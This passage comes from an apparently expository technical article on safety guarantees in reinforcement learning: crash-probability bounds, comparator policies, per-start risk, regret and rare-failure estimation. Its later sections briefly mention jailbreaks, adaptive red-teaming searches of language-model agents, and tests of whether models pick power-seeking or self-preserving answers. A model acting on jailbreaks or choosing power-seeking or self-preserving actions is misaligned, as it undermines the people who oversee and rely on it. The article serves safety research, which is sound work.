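The researchers acknowledge this. Laroche and colleagues call safety "an overloaded term" and say they address uncertainty about the environment. Thomas asks how to ensure that an "improved" policy doesn't behave less desirably, and treats this as a different notion of safety. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that safe policy improvement assumes a safe baseline. They add a separate safety guarantee, which requires knowing which states are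 unsafe.

#### How risk survives an improvement

SPIBB, the algorithm that Laroche and colleagues propose, counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the baseline. SPIBB gives the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the highest estimated return. If the operator occasionally turns into a dangerous alley, the robot may copy that turn because the logs contain too few examples of it. On the well-documented main road, the robot drives faster if the time saved is worth more than the extra crashes.

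For a task with ten situations, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and returns of up to 1,000 in size, the theorem's threshold for ζ = 1 is about 44 billion records of an action in a situation. (A large estimated improvement would lower this figure, because the theorem subtracts the improvement from the possible loss.) Realistic logs contain far fewer records, so the program would copy the operator everywhere and crash exactly as often as the operator does.

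Laroche and colleagues treat the threshold as a setting to tune, and they test the method in simulation. They repeat the training 100,000 times on random datasets and report the average result both over all runs and over the worst 1%. Each run's result is the trained policy's expected return, so the worst runs reflect unlucky datasets, not disastrous episodes. A policy that accepts a few crashes in exchange for speed could still do well on this measure.

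Petrik and colleagues propose a method for finding the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the baseline. It compares the two policies under each plausible model of the environment. A more common test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, which is so strict that the baseline can fail when compared with itself. The proposed method is more precise, but it can leave the level of risk unknown. Suppose the logs are consistent with crashes on either 0.1% or 2% of trips along a stretch of road. If both policies use that stretch equally, the uncertainty cancels out, and the method can certify the new policy as no worse without anyone knowing which crash rate is right.

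#### Setting the minimum return

The definition that Thomas and colleagues use is more flexible, because the minimum return need not be the current policy's. Call the minimum J_min. Since J = J0 − L·p, a policy whose expected return is at least J_min satisfies

p(π) ≤ (J0(π) − J_min)/L.

If no delivery can earn more than 10 and the penalty for a crash is 1,000, requiring an expected return of at least 9 guarantees a crash probability of at most 0.1%, however often the operator crashes. If the algorithm cannot certify a candidate policy, it reports that it found no solution.

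The certificate's reliability depends on the statistical test used to produce it. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the logs to find a candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower bound on its expected return. One version of the test makes no additional assumptions but tends to be very cautious. Another uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average return is normally distributed. They point out that this assumption can make the test too cautious when a few values are extremely high, as often happens when old logs are reweighted to evaluate a new policy.

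Rare crashes can cause the opposite error. Suppose the fast robot is the candidate and the test set contains 1,000 of its own deliveries. With a crash rate of 0.1%, about 37% of these test sets contain no crash. Every return is then 10, so the t-test's lower bound is also 10, which is above the true expected return of 9. The t-test is supposed to make this error in at most 5% of cases.

#### Separate requirements for task and safety

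Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, address the exchange of risk for task return directly. They consider tasks with several reward signals and point out that a large gain on one can hide a loss on another in the weighted total. Their algorithms require the new policy to be no worse than the baseline on each signal, within a tolerance ζ. If one signal is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, this gives

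p(π) ≤ p(π_b) + ζ.

Extra task return no longer matters, though the baseline's own risk remains.

One test of the idea used 100 random grids, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly and avoid pits. A policy failed if it took longer than the baseline or spent more time in pits. Maximizing a weighted total of the two signals often produced failures, and more data didn't help. With suitable settings, the methods with separate requirements failed in less than the permitted 10% of cases. The contrast is partly due to the test's design, because some weightings gave one signal no weight.

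Their other experiment used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis. One reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 whenever the policy chose a treatment that doctors had rarely used for patients in a similar state. The table shows the estimated results when the algorithms optimized only for survival. The last column adds the two rewards with equal weight.

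| Policy | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty | Equal-weight total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 | 51.2 |
| Survival return only | 97.7 | 27.6 | 70.0 |
| Separate requirements | 66.1 | 13.4 | 52.7 |

A test on the total would accept the policy in the middle row, although its rare-treatment penalty is twice the doctors'. These figures are estimates from old records, and a rare treatment isn't necessarily harmful. A survival return of 97.7 would mean that almost nobody died, which is a reason to distrust the estimate. Satija and colleagues warn against treating the policies as ready for hospital use.

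### When the comparator enters a penalized danger zone

Lipton and colleagues' intrinsic fear method penalizes an agent before a catastrophe happens. They define a danger zone of states from which a catastrophe is a few steps away. A fear model learns to predict the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within those few steps, and the penalty is this probability multiplied by a factor λ.

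Their first theorem bounds how much this penalty can reduce the ordinary return. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and returns are averages per step instead of sums. Let d be the share of steps that an optimal policy for the original task spends in the danger zone. (The paper calls this share ε, but it is not a return gap.) With an accurate fear model, the penalty lowers that policy's return by at most λd. The best policy for the penalized task does at least as well on that task, and removing the penalty cannot lower its return. Its return on the original task is therefore at most λd below the optimum.

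In the Atari experiments λ was 0.5, so a policy that spends 2% of its steps in the danger zone would lose at most 0.01 per step. In a simpler game about climbing a hill λ was 40, and the same 2% would allow a loss of up to 0.8 out of a possible 1. The theorem therefore guarantees a small loss only if the original optimal policy rarely enters the zone or λ is small.

For a bound on danger, the comparator's loss of λd is a problem, because it lowers the standard that the learned policy has to meet. Suppose we take the original optimal policy as the comparator but measure returns with the penalty included. A learned policy with the same ordinary reward can then spend a share d of its steps in the danger zone and have no gap. If its gap is ε, its share can be as high as

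d + ε/λ.

A larger λ shrinks the second term but leaves d unchanged.

The best policy for the penalized task is a better comparator. It cannot spend a larger share of its steps in the zone than the original optimal policy, because it would then incur a larger penalty without earning more ordinary reward. But it may still enter the zone if the reward there is high enough.

The Atari experiments, which counted every lost life as a catastrophe, may include an example. In Asteroids, agents with the fear penalty scored higher than ordinary agents and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they scored higher but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have found a strategy that gives them a strong incentive to trade lives for points, but leave this for further study.

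### Choosing a safer comparator

If the baseline is too risky, we can compare the learned policy with a safer one that the logs cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues state their results for the optimal policy but note that the analysis works for any competing policy. We don't need to choose the comparator before running a pessimistic program. In the one-step proof, the same lower estimates give a guarantee against every action at once. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) obtains safe policy improvement as a special case, provided that the data-collecting policy rarely takes actions that are scarce in its own data.

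If the logs cover a policy π_s that never crashes, such as a careful human mentor's, we can therefore write

p(π) ≤ [ε + J0(π) − J0(π_s)]/L,

where ε is now the gap against π_s. The comparator's risk has disappeared, but the other terms may be larger. If only 1% of the logged trips follow the safe policy, its coverage coefficient could be about 100. At the standard rate, ε would then be about ten times as large as for a policy that accounts for nearly all the trips.

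A safe comparator that earns much less can give a looser bound, because the learned policy can offset more crashes with extra task return. Suppose the penalty is again 100, and a robot that drives at walking pace earns 5 and never crashes. The learned policy earns 12 and crashes in 4% of deliveries, so its expected return is 8, which satisfies a guarantee against the slow robot with ε = 0. The bound is (12 − 5)/100 = 7%, compared with 4% for the risky operator.

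To see why, substitute J(π_c) = J0(π_c) − L·p(π_c) into the general inequality. It becomes

p(π) ≤ [J0(π) + ε − J(π_c)]/L.

The comparator's crash probability no longer appears separately in the bound. The bound depends on the comparator only through J(π_c) − ε, the learned policy's guaranteed expected return. The best comparator is the one with the highest value of J(π_c) − ε, whether or not it ever crashes. A safe policy gives a better bound than a risky one only if the penalty is large enough to give the safe policy the higher value.

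The table compares the operator, who earns 10 and crashes in 2% of deliveries, with the slow robot. It assumes that ε is zero for both and that no policy can earn more than 12 before penalties.

| Penalty | Operator's return | Slow robot's return | Bound from operator | Bound from slow robot |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 8 | 5 | 4% | 7% |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | −10 | 5 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
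| 10,000 | −190 | 5 | 2.02% | 0.07% |

At a penalty of 1,000, the slow robot is clearly the better comparator. The remaining 0.7% comes from the 7 points by which a learned policy's task return could exceed the slow robot's. The designer could reduce that gap by capping the task reward. If no delivery could earn more than 6 before penalties, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but the cap would remove the incentive to make deliveries worth more than 6. The designer could also limit how far the learned policy may depart from the safe one.

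Someone also has to establish that the slow robot is safe. A thousand slow trips without a crash show only that, at 95% confidence, its crash rate is below about 0.3%. With a crash penalty of 1,000, a rate of 0.3% would lower the slow robot's expected return from 5 to 2 and raise the bound on the learned policy from 0.7% to 1%. A calculation of braking distances at walking pace might provide stronger evidence than the trip records.

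## What can an average over starting situations hide?

Expected return averages over starting situations, so a robot can have a small return gap and still fail badly in rare conditions.

### The icy start

For a starting situation s, let g(s) = V^{π_c}(s) − V^π(s) be the return that the learned policy gives up, on average, in episodes that begin in s. Weighting these gaps by the start distribution gives

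J(π_c) − J(π) = Σ ρ(s) · g(s).

Suppose that one delivery in 1,000 starts on ice. The operator never crashes and earns 10 from every start. The robot matches the operator on dry starts but crashes on every icy one, for a return of −990. Its average gap is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

With ε = 1 and ℓ = 1,000, the basic bound gives p ≤ 0.1%, which equals the robot's crash probability. The bound is correct, but every delivery that starts on ice ends in a crash. A robot that crashes in 0.1% of deliveries from every start would have the same average gap and the same p.

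### What still holds at a single start

Suppose that the comparator is optimal from every start. No policy can then beat it anywhere, so no g(s) is negative, and no single term of the sum can exceed the total. This means that ρ(s)·g(s) ≤ ε, and so

g(s) ≤ ε/ρ(s).

Let p(s) be the crash probability for episodes that begin in s. If the two assumptions behind the basic bound hold for these episodes, the same argument gives

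p(s) ≤ ε/(ρ(s)·ℓ).

For ε = 1 and ℓ = 1,000, the limits are as follows.

| Share of deliveries with this start | Gap at this start, at most | Crash probability from this start, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | no limit |

If a start is rarer than ε/ℓ, here one in 1,000, the right side exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the robot crashing every time it starts there.

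Every start is rare if we describe it in enough detail, because no two mornings are identical. But the inequalities also hold for groups of starts, such as all icy starts. We can also bound how common bad starts are without identifying them. Starts with a gap of t or more contribute at least t times their total probability to the average gap, so their total probability is at most ε/t. With ε = 1, at most 1% of deliveries begin where the gap is 100 points or more.

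Lowering ε is an inefficient way to protect the icy deliveries. To bring their crash probability down to 0.1%, the average gap would have to fall from 1 to 0.001, which takes a million times as much data at the standard rate. The engineers could instead certify a gap of 1 over icy deliveries alone. If driving on ice is about as hard to learn as driving in general, they would need about as many icy trips as the original guarantee needed trips in total. Collecting those trips from ordinary logs would take 1,000 times as long as collecting the original data, but the depot could also deliberately send robots out on icy mornings.

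### When gains on some starts cancel losses on others

These per-start limits can fail if the comparator isn't optimal. Suppose the comparator is the slow robot, whose return is 9 from every start. The robot that crashes on every icy start also averages 9, like the fast robot, so the average gap is zero. If the per-start limit still applied, the gap on ice would also be zero, but it is 999. The robot gains 1 point over the comparator on each dry start, so 999 dry starts offset one crash.

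The gap in expected return can also be zero when neither policy drives faster than the other. Suppose an operator crashes on every foggy start and a robot crashes on every icy one. If fog and ice are equally common and the two policies otherwise earn the same, their losses cancel in the average.

We can repair the limits if we know that the learned policy gains at most b on any start. The gains elsewhere can then offset at most (1 − ρ(s))·b, so

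g(s) ≤ [ε + (1 − ρ(s))·b]/ρ(s).

With ε = 0, b = 1 and one icy start in 1,000, this gives 999, which is the true gap on ice. Similarly, starts with a gap of t or more have a total probability of at most (ε + b)/(t + b).

Gaps in expected return can cancel in the average even when the comparator is the best available policy. If the robot has no sensor for ice, it must choose one speed for all mornings, and the speed with the highest expected return may be too fast for ice. A slower policy then does better than the comparator on icy mornings and worse on dry ones.

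Crash probabilities cannot cancel in this way, because none of them is negative. So p(s) is at most p/ρ(s) whatever the comparator, and any upper bound on p, divided by ρ(s), is also an upper bound on p(s).

### When the mix of starts changes

Suppose that the company moves the robot to a depot where starts have probabilities ρ′(s) instead of ρ(s). If the robot's crash probability from each start stays the same, its new overall crash probability is

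p′ = Σ ρ′(s)·p(s) = Σ [ρ′(s)/ρ(s)]·ρ(s)·p(s) ≤ M·p,

where M is the largest ratio ρ′(s)/ρ(s). If 20% of starts at the new depot are icy, M = 0.2/0.001 = 200, and the bound is 200 × 0.1% = 20%. The robot reaches it exactly, since it crashes on all the icy starts and nowhere else.

The ratio is infinite if the new depot has starts that never occurred at the old one. A different bound still works, because moving a share m of the probability from some starts to others can raise the crash probability by at most m. Suppose 1% of deliveries at the new depot begin on a ferry and the other starts keep their proportions. The old guarantee doesn't limit the crash probability for the ferry deliveries, but p′ is still at most 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%.

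An adversary can choose the worst start every time. Ordering parcels only on icy mornings, for example, raises the crash probability to 100%. In general, Uesato and colleagues state, the quickest way to produce a failure, on average, is to repeat the start with the highest failure probability. For language models, the start is the prompt, and users choose it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists two kinds of shift that can make catastrophic failures much more common. People create one kind deliberately with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The other kind arises by accident, when a model pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation.

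If the training environment contains no ice, a gap measured there can be zero while the real gap is large. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, study the difference in true return between the best policy and one that is optimal only in a mistaken model of the world. Suppose that in a model without ice, a quick policy returns 10 and a careful one 9.5. At the depot with 20% icy starts, the quick policy crashes on every icy start and averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−990) = −190. The model's estimate is therefore 200 points too high for the quick policy and correct for the careful one. Jin and Lee's lower bound on the true gap is this 200-point overestimate minus the quick policy's apparent advantage of 0.5, which gives 199.5, exactly the true difference between the two policies.

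Jin and Lee conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex environments, however intensively developers test under a fixed view of the world. The theorem they cite shows only that whenever a task has at least three situations and two steps, one can construct a mistaken model with a catastrophic gap. It doesn't establish that any particular developer's model is mistaken in this way. Their recommendation to keep stress-testing systems after deployment is reasonable even if such failures aren't inevitable.

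### Searching for the starts that fail

If failures cluster on a few starts, testing those starts first can save a lot of time. Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2018 with their driving task, where the start was the shape of the race track, and their humanoid task, where it was the initial standing pose. The median trained driver crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, and the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000.

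The finished humanoid agents almost never failed, so they provided too few examples to train a program to predict failures. The researchers instead trained the predictor on records from earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed more often. Its inputs were the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. This approach works if the same starting situations are difficult for weak and strong agents. The predictor can then rank the situations correctly even if it greatly overestimates how often the finished agent fails.

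To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

The tests now contain too many difficult starts, so estimating the failure rate requires a correction. Importance sampling weights each result by how common its start is in reality relative to the tests. Suppose half of the robot's 100 test deliveries start on ice, but only one in 1,000 real deliveries does. Each icy crash then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. If all 50 icy deliveries crash and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%, which is correct. If the 100 deliveries were drawn at random instead, there would be a 90% chance that none started on ice.

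Uesato and colleagues sampled starting situations in proportion to their natural frequency times the square root of their predicted failure probability. This minimizes the variance of the estimate if the predictions are exact. The table compares random and guided testing. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the last two rows show how many episodes it took for the estimate to come within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of runs.

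| Episodes required | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Finding one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

Guided search reduced the searching needed by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The reduction in total time was smaller because the predictor needed training. For the humanoid, random search took 77 hours on average, while guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

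The researchers also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 versions had never failed, so those tests gave no way to rank them. The version selected by guided testing failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have selected. Later versions weren't consistently safer, although expected return usually rises during training in such tasks.

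If the predictor underestimates the risk of a dangerous start, the tests rarely include that start, and the estimated failure rate is usually too low. Running random tests alongside the guided ones partly guards against this and at most doubles the amount of testing. The tests also drew only from the known distribution of tracks and poses, so they could not reveal failures on starts outside it.

### Searching for failures of language-model agents

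Researchers now run similar searches on language-model agents, which use tools to browse websites or edit code. In the agent tests of *CART* (2026), replaying a fixed set of prompts produced almost no failures, while an adaptive search found substantial failure rates for every model. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collects 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent configurations on 10 benchmarks. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directs a limited testing budget towards failures with serious consequences.

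These searches help developers find faults to repair, but the share of tests that fail isn't an estimate of p. An adaptive search deliberately over-represents difficult cases, and *CART* warns against reading its results as real-world prevalence. Researchers could correct for this with importance weights only if they knew how often each test case occurs in ordinary use. A search that finds no failures also cannot establish safety. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and argues for methods that estimate the risk without finding a failing input.

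### Estimating rare failures from a fixed prompt

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

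Ordinary tests can easily miss such rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores obscure the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, although the first means 100 times as many failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) criticizes safety reports that treat zero observed failures as a finding. For example, it cites an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of deception in 2,800 runs, which at 95% confidence still allows a rate of up to about 0.1%.

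Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the starting situations. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.01%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful.

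The altered model must also produce all the important kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalizes the altered model for straying too far from the original while training it to fail. For some events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the paper reports an average efficiency gain of more than 800-fold, including the computation used for training. The work is motivated by agents that might delete a database or make an irreversible payment, but the experiments used text models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters because checking such small probabilities takes so many samples.

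Reichherzer and colleagues use extrapolation as well as importance sampling. They compare a model before and after safety training, reverse the change, and push further in that direction until failures are common. They then measure the failure rate and extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, back to the safe model to estimate its failure rate. With about 1,000 labelled answers per estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of independent measurements.

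Extrapolation can miss a kind of failure that the altered model doesn't make more common. A comment on the post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gives the example of a model that may call the user a "numbskull" or a "buffoon". If the alteration makes only "numbskull" more likely, the estimated rate of insults will leave out the cases where the model says "buffoon".

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare failures without altering the model. Their method pauses answers partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in the rare, dangerous-looking groups, drops some of the ordinary ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average however the method forms the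 groups, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

### From one prompt to many

All four methods estimate p(s) for a chosen prompt, but a developer also needs to know how the risk varies across prompts. Angell and colleagues found that it can vary greatly even between prompts with the same meaning. They had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

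They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unseen prompts closely resembled prompts in the evaluation set. Predicting risk on new topics would be a harder test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest failure probability in a large set of prompts from a much smaller set. They assume that, for large enough sets, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the expected highest failure probability. If the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for 100,000. In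 practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest-risk prompts.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low in 34% of cases. The researchers also tested whether different standing instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. There, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it carries out a task.

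The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that such forecasts are usually too high, but can be too low if the test set misses a rare group of inputs with a high failure rate. For example, the robot crashes every time it starts on ice, but a test on 100 random deliveries has a 90% chance of including no icy start, and the results from dry streets would give no sign of the problem.

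## What does the bound say about repeated use and continued learning?

The bound on p covers a single delivery. A depot makes thousands of deliveries, so even a small risk per delivery can add up to a large total risk.

### Running the same policy many times

If a robot crashes with probability p in each delivery and the deliveries are independent, the probability of at least one crash in N deliveries is

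1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.1%, this is about 63% after 1,000 deliveries and over 99% after 5,000.

Suppose that we want to keep this lifetime probability below a target q. The probability of at least one crash is never more than N·p, so when p ≤ ε/ℓ holds, it is enough that

ε ≤ q·ℓ/N.

For a 1% target over 1,000 deliveries with ℓ = 1,000, the gap must be at most 0.01 instead of 1. The limit N·p doesn't require the deliveries to be independent. If the crashes cluster on a few icy mornings, the expected number of crashes is still N·p, but the chance of at least one is lower.

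At the standard rate, the number of logged deliveries must grow with the square of N. In the earlier example with K² = 200, meeting the 1% target over 1,000 deliveries takes about 2 trillion logged deliveries, or 20 million at the 1/n rate. A service life ten times as long multiplies the first figure by 100 and the second by 10.

Unlike ε, the confidence level δ isn't multiplied by N, because whether the logs are representative is settled once for the whole life of the policy. If we include the chance of unrepresentative logs, the probability of at least one crash is at most δ + N·ε/ℓ. With δ = 5%, no value of ε can bring this limit down to 1%. Reducing δ takes little extra data, because the amount required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

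### Learning on the job

Now suppose that the robot keeps learning and uses a new policy π_k in each episode k. Its regret R_N is the sum of the gaps J(π_c) − J(π_k) over N episodes. If the two assumptions behind the basic bound hold for each of these policies, each crash probability p_k is at most that episode's gap divided by ℓ. Adding up the episodes gives

expected number of crashes = Σ p_k ≤ R_N/ℓ.

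The table shows the result for a regret of 50√N and ℓ = 1,000.

| Deliveries | Regret | Expected crashes, at most | Crashes per delivery, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.005% |

Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than N, so the average gap shrinks to zero. Between the last two rows, the crash rate falls tenfold, but the limit on the number of crashes rises tenfold. After 400 deliveries, the bound allows for the robot being certain to crash at least once.

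Regret can grow much more slowly if every wrong action has a clearly lower expected return than the best action. With a regret of 500·ln N, for example, the limit on the number of crashes would rise only from 4.6 over 10,000 deliveries to 6.9 over a million.

Extra task return weakens the bound more here than in a single episode because it accumulates across episodes. If crash-free episodes can average b more than the comparator, the limit on crashes becomes (R_N + N·b)/(ℓ + b). For the earlier operator with b = 0.5 and ℓ = 999.5, the limit over a million deliveries is 550 crashes instead of 50. A comparator's own crashes add up in the same way.

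### Counting unsafe episodes in control

*Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2020) proves a bound of this kind for a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At the start of each episode, the controller draws a set of system parameters at random from its current beliefs and plans as if they were correct. It then updates its beliefs based on what happened.

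The system must stay within certain limits, such as a maximum speed. The controller plans with a tighter limit that leaves a margin δ₀, and it pays a penalty in proportion to the slack, which is the amount by which it exceeds the tighter limit. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let the expected reward per step lie between −c_R and c_R. Theorem III.5 requires a penalty per unit of slack of at least

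(2T·c_R + c_δ)/δ₀,

where c_δ is a positive number of the designer's choice. It also assumes that the controller would have an expected slack of zero if it knew the true parameters. The number of unsafe episodes is then at most the regret divided by c_δ, rounded up.

The reasoning is the same as for the general inequality. An episode that exceeds the real limit has a slack of more than δ₀, so its penalty is at least 2T·c_R + c_δ. The controller can gain at most 2T·c_R in ordinary reward over the episode, so an unsafe episode adds at least c_δ to the regret. With T = 10, c_R = 1, c_δ = 20 and δ₀ = 0.1, the penalty must be at least 400 per unit of slack, and a total regret of 1,000 allows at most 50 unsafe episodes.

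For linear systems with suitable rewards, the regret bound grows roughly with √N, so the share of unsafe episodes shrinks to zero as N grows. Choosing a larger c_δ doesn't reduce the number of unsafe episodes without limit, because the penalty is part of the return and a constant in the regret bound grows with the penalty.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, because in its proof an episode is unsafe only if the slack at some step, averaged over disturbances and starting states, exceeds δ₀. Suppose that in 5% of runs a controller exceeds the tighter limit by 1, and in the rest it respects that limit. Its average slack is 0.05, so with δ₀ = 0.1 the episode counts as safe, although the controller breaks the real limit in 5% of runs. The regret is also an average over the systems the designer considered possible beforehand, so the theorem doesn't bound the number of unsafe episodes for any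 particular system.

The assumption that the controller with the true parameters has zero average slack is demanding too. Slack is never negative, so this controller must practically never cross the tighter limit. Both of the paper's simulations include normally distributed disturbances, which means the assumption can hold only approximately there. The proof also appears to require that the learner never outperform this controller. But the controller ignores disturbances when it plans, so it isn't exactly optimal, and a learner's gains over it in some episodes could offset the loss from an unsafe one.

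In one simulation, a drone searched for the most informative position in strong winds. Because the Bayesian controller explored, it violated the constraints more in the early episodes than a controller that always used its best estimate. Wabersich and Zeilinger report that this exploration made later episodes safe and kept the regret bounded, while the other controller's regret kept growing.

### Certificates for single episodes

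A regret of 5,000 over 10,000 deliveries could come from a gap of 0.5 in each one, or from five deliveries that were certain to end in a crash and 9,995 perfect ones. A regret bound doesn't distinguish these cases. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proposes a guarantee that limits how many episodes can have a gap above any given size, but it doesn't identify which ones.

In *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), the learner reports a limit on its gap before each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these limits are correct. If the limit for the next delivery is ε_k, then p_k ≤ ε_k/ℓ under the usual assumptions. The depot could let the robot drive when ε_k is at most 0.1 and have a human steer otherwise. Each delivery the robot drives would then have a crash probability of at most 0.01%. Steier recommends using certificates in this way, as a test a policy must pass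 before deployment.

The learner needs little extra work to produce the certificate. It explores by choosing whatever looks best under optimistic estimates, so it already has an upper bound on the optimal return. It can calculate a lower bound on its current policy's return from the same data. If no policy can average more than 10 and the current one averages at least 9.9, the certificate is the difference, 0.1. Dann and colleagues also prove limits on the sum of the certificates, so the learner cannot satisfy the definition by reporting huge values forever.

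A certificate can depend on conditions observed at the start. The paper's example is a patient with an unusual medical background, where the learner has little experience with similar patients. Similarly, a robot that can measure the temperature could report a large certificate on an icy morning and leave the delivery to a human. This would protect deliveries that start in rare conditions, whose risk is hidden by an average over all starts.

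The first certificates are too large to be useful because the learner still knows almost nothing. If a human drives whenever the certificate is large, the robot loses the experience that would have reduced the certificate, unless it can learn from the human's driving. The certificates also concern only the expected return. Dann and colleagues consider certificates for the variability of the return relevant to high-stakes uses, but leave them to future work.

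### How much regret varies between runs

Regret varies from one learning run to another, because the policies depend on the data the robot happens to collect. An average regret of 5,000 over 10,000 deliveries could come from one run in 100 with a regret of 500,000 and 99 runs with none. The average number of crashes is still at most five, but the depot with the high-regret run could have 500.

Most theorems address this by bounding the regret at one confidence level chosen in advance. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, instead bound the probability that regret exceeds x for every sufficiently large x. For N episodes of H steps, the bound first falls roughly like

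exp(−x²/(H³N)),

again without constants and logarithms. This is the rapid decline of a normal distribution. Beyond a certain x, the bound falls more slowly or stops falling, depending on the version of the algorithm.

A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much the learner explores. A higher α makes extremely bad runs less likely but raises the bound on expected regret, which contains a term proportional to N^α. Khodadadian and Moharrami cite earlier work on one-step tasks in which algorithms tuned to minimize expected regret had a high chance of very large regret. A developer who cares about crashes may therefore prefer a learner with somewhat higher average regret.

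The constants make the theorem hard to use at realistic scales. It requires a task with a limited number of situations and a smallest positive shortfall Δ. With ten situations, two actions, ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and Δ = 0.1, the bound starts to fall only once the regret exceeds about 89 million, even without counting the N^α term. Since an episode can add at most 10 to the regret, the bound is informative only after about 9 million episodes.

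Even with a perfect bound on regret, the number of crashes would vary somewhat. If the crash probabilities over a run add up to 5 and each is small, the number of crashes roughly follows a Poisson distribution, with a 0.5% chance of 12 or more.

### When a crash cannot be undone

Dividing regret by ℓ to count crashes assumes that the depot sends out another robot after each one. If a crash destroys the only robot, there is no next episode, so a learner that needs a few crashes to learn fails at the first one.

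*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state from which lost reward can never be recovered. No learner can be guaranteed to avoid traps in an unknown environment, for the same reason that no program could choose correctly in both towns with the unexplored alley.

Most regret theorems avoid the problem by assuming that traps don't exist or that the learner returns to the start after each episode. Others measure regret only from the state the learner has reached. A learner in a trap then has no further regret, because all its actions are equally useless. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to have sublinear regret in this sense across many environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

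If we do compare the learner with a policy that never entered the trap, a permanent catastrophe becomes very expensive. Suppose that this comparator earns 1 at every step, which is the most possible, and a trapped learner earns nothing. A learner that is in the trap by step t loses at least T − t over a lifetime of T steps, so

probability of being trapped by step t ≤ regret/(T − t).

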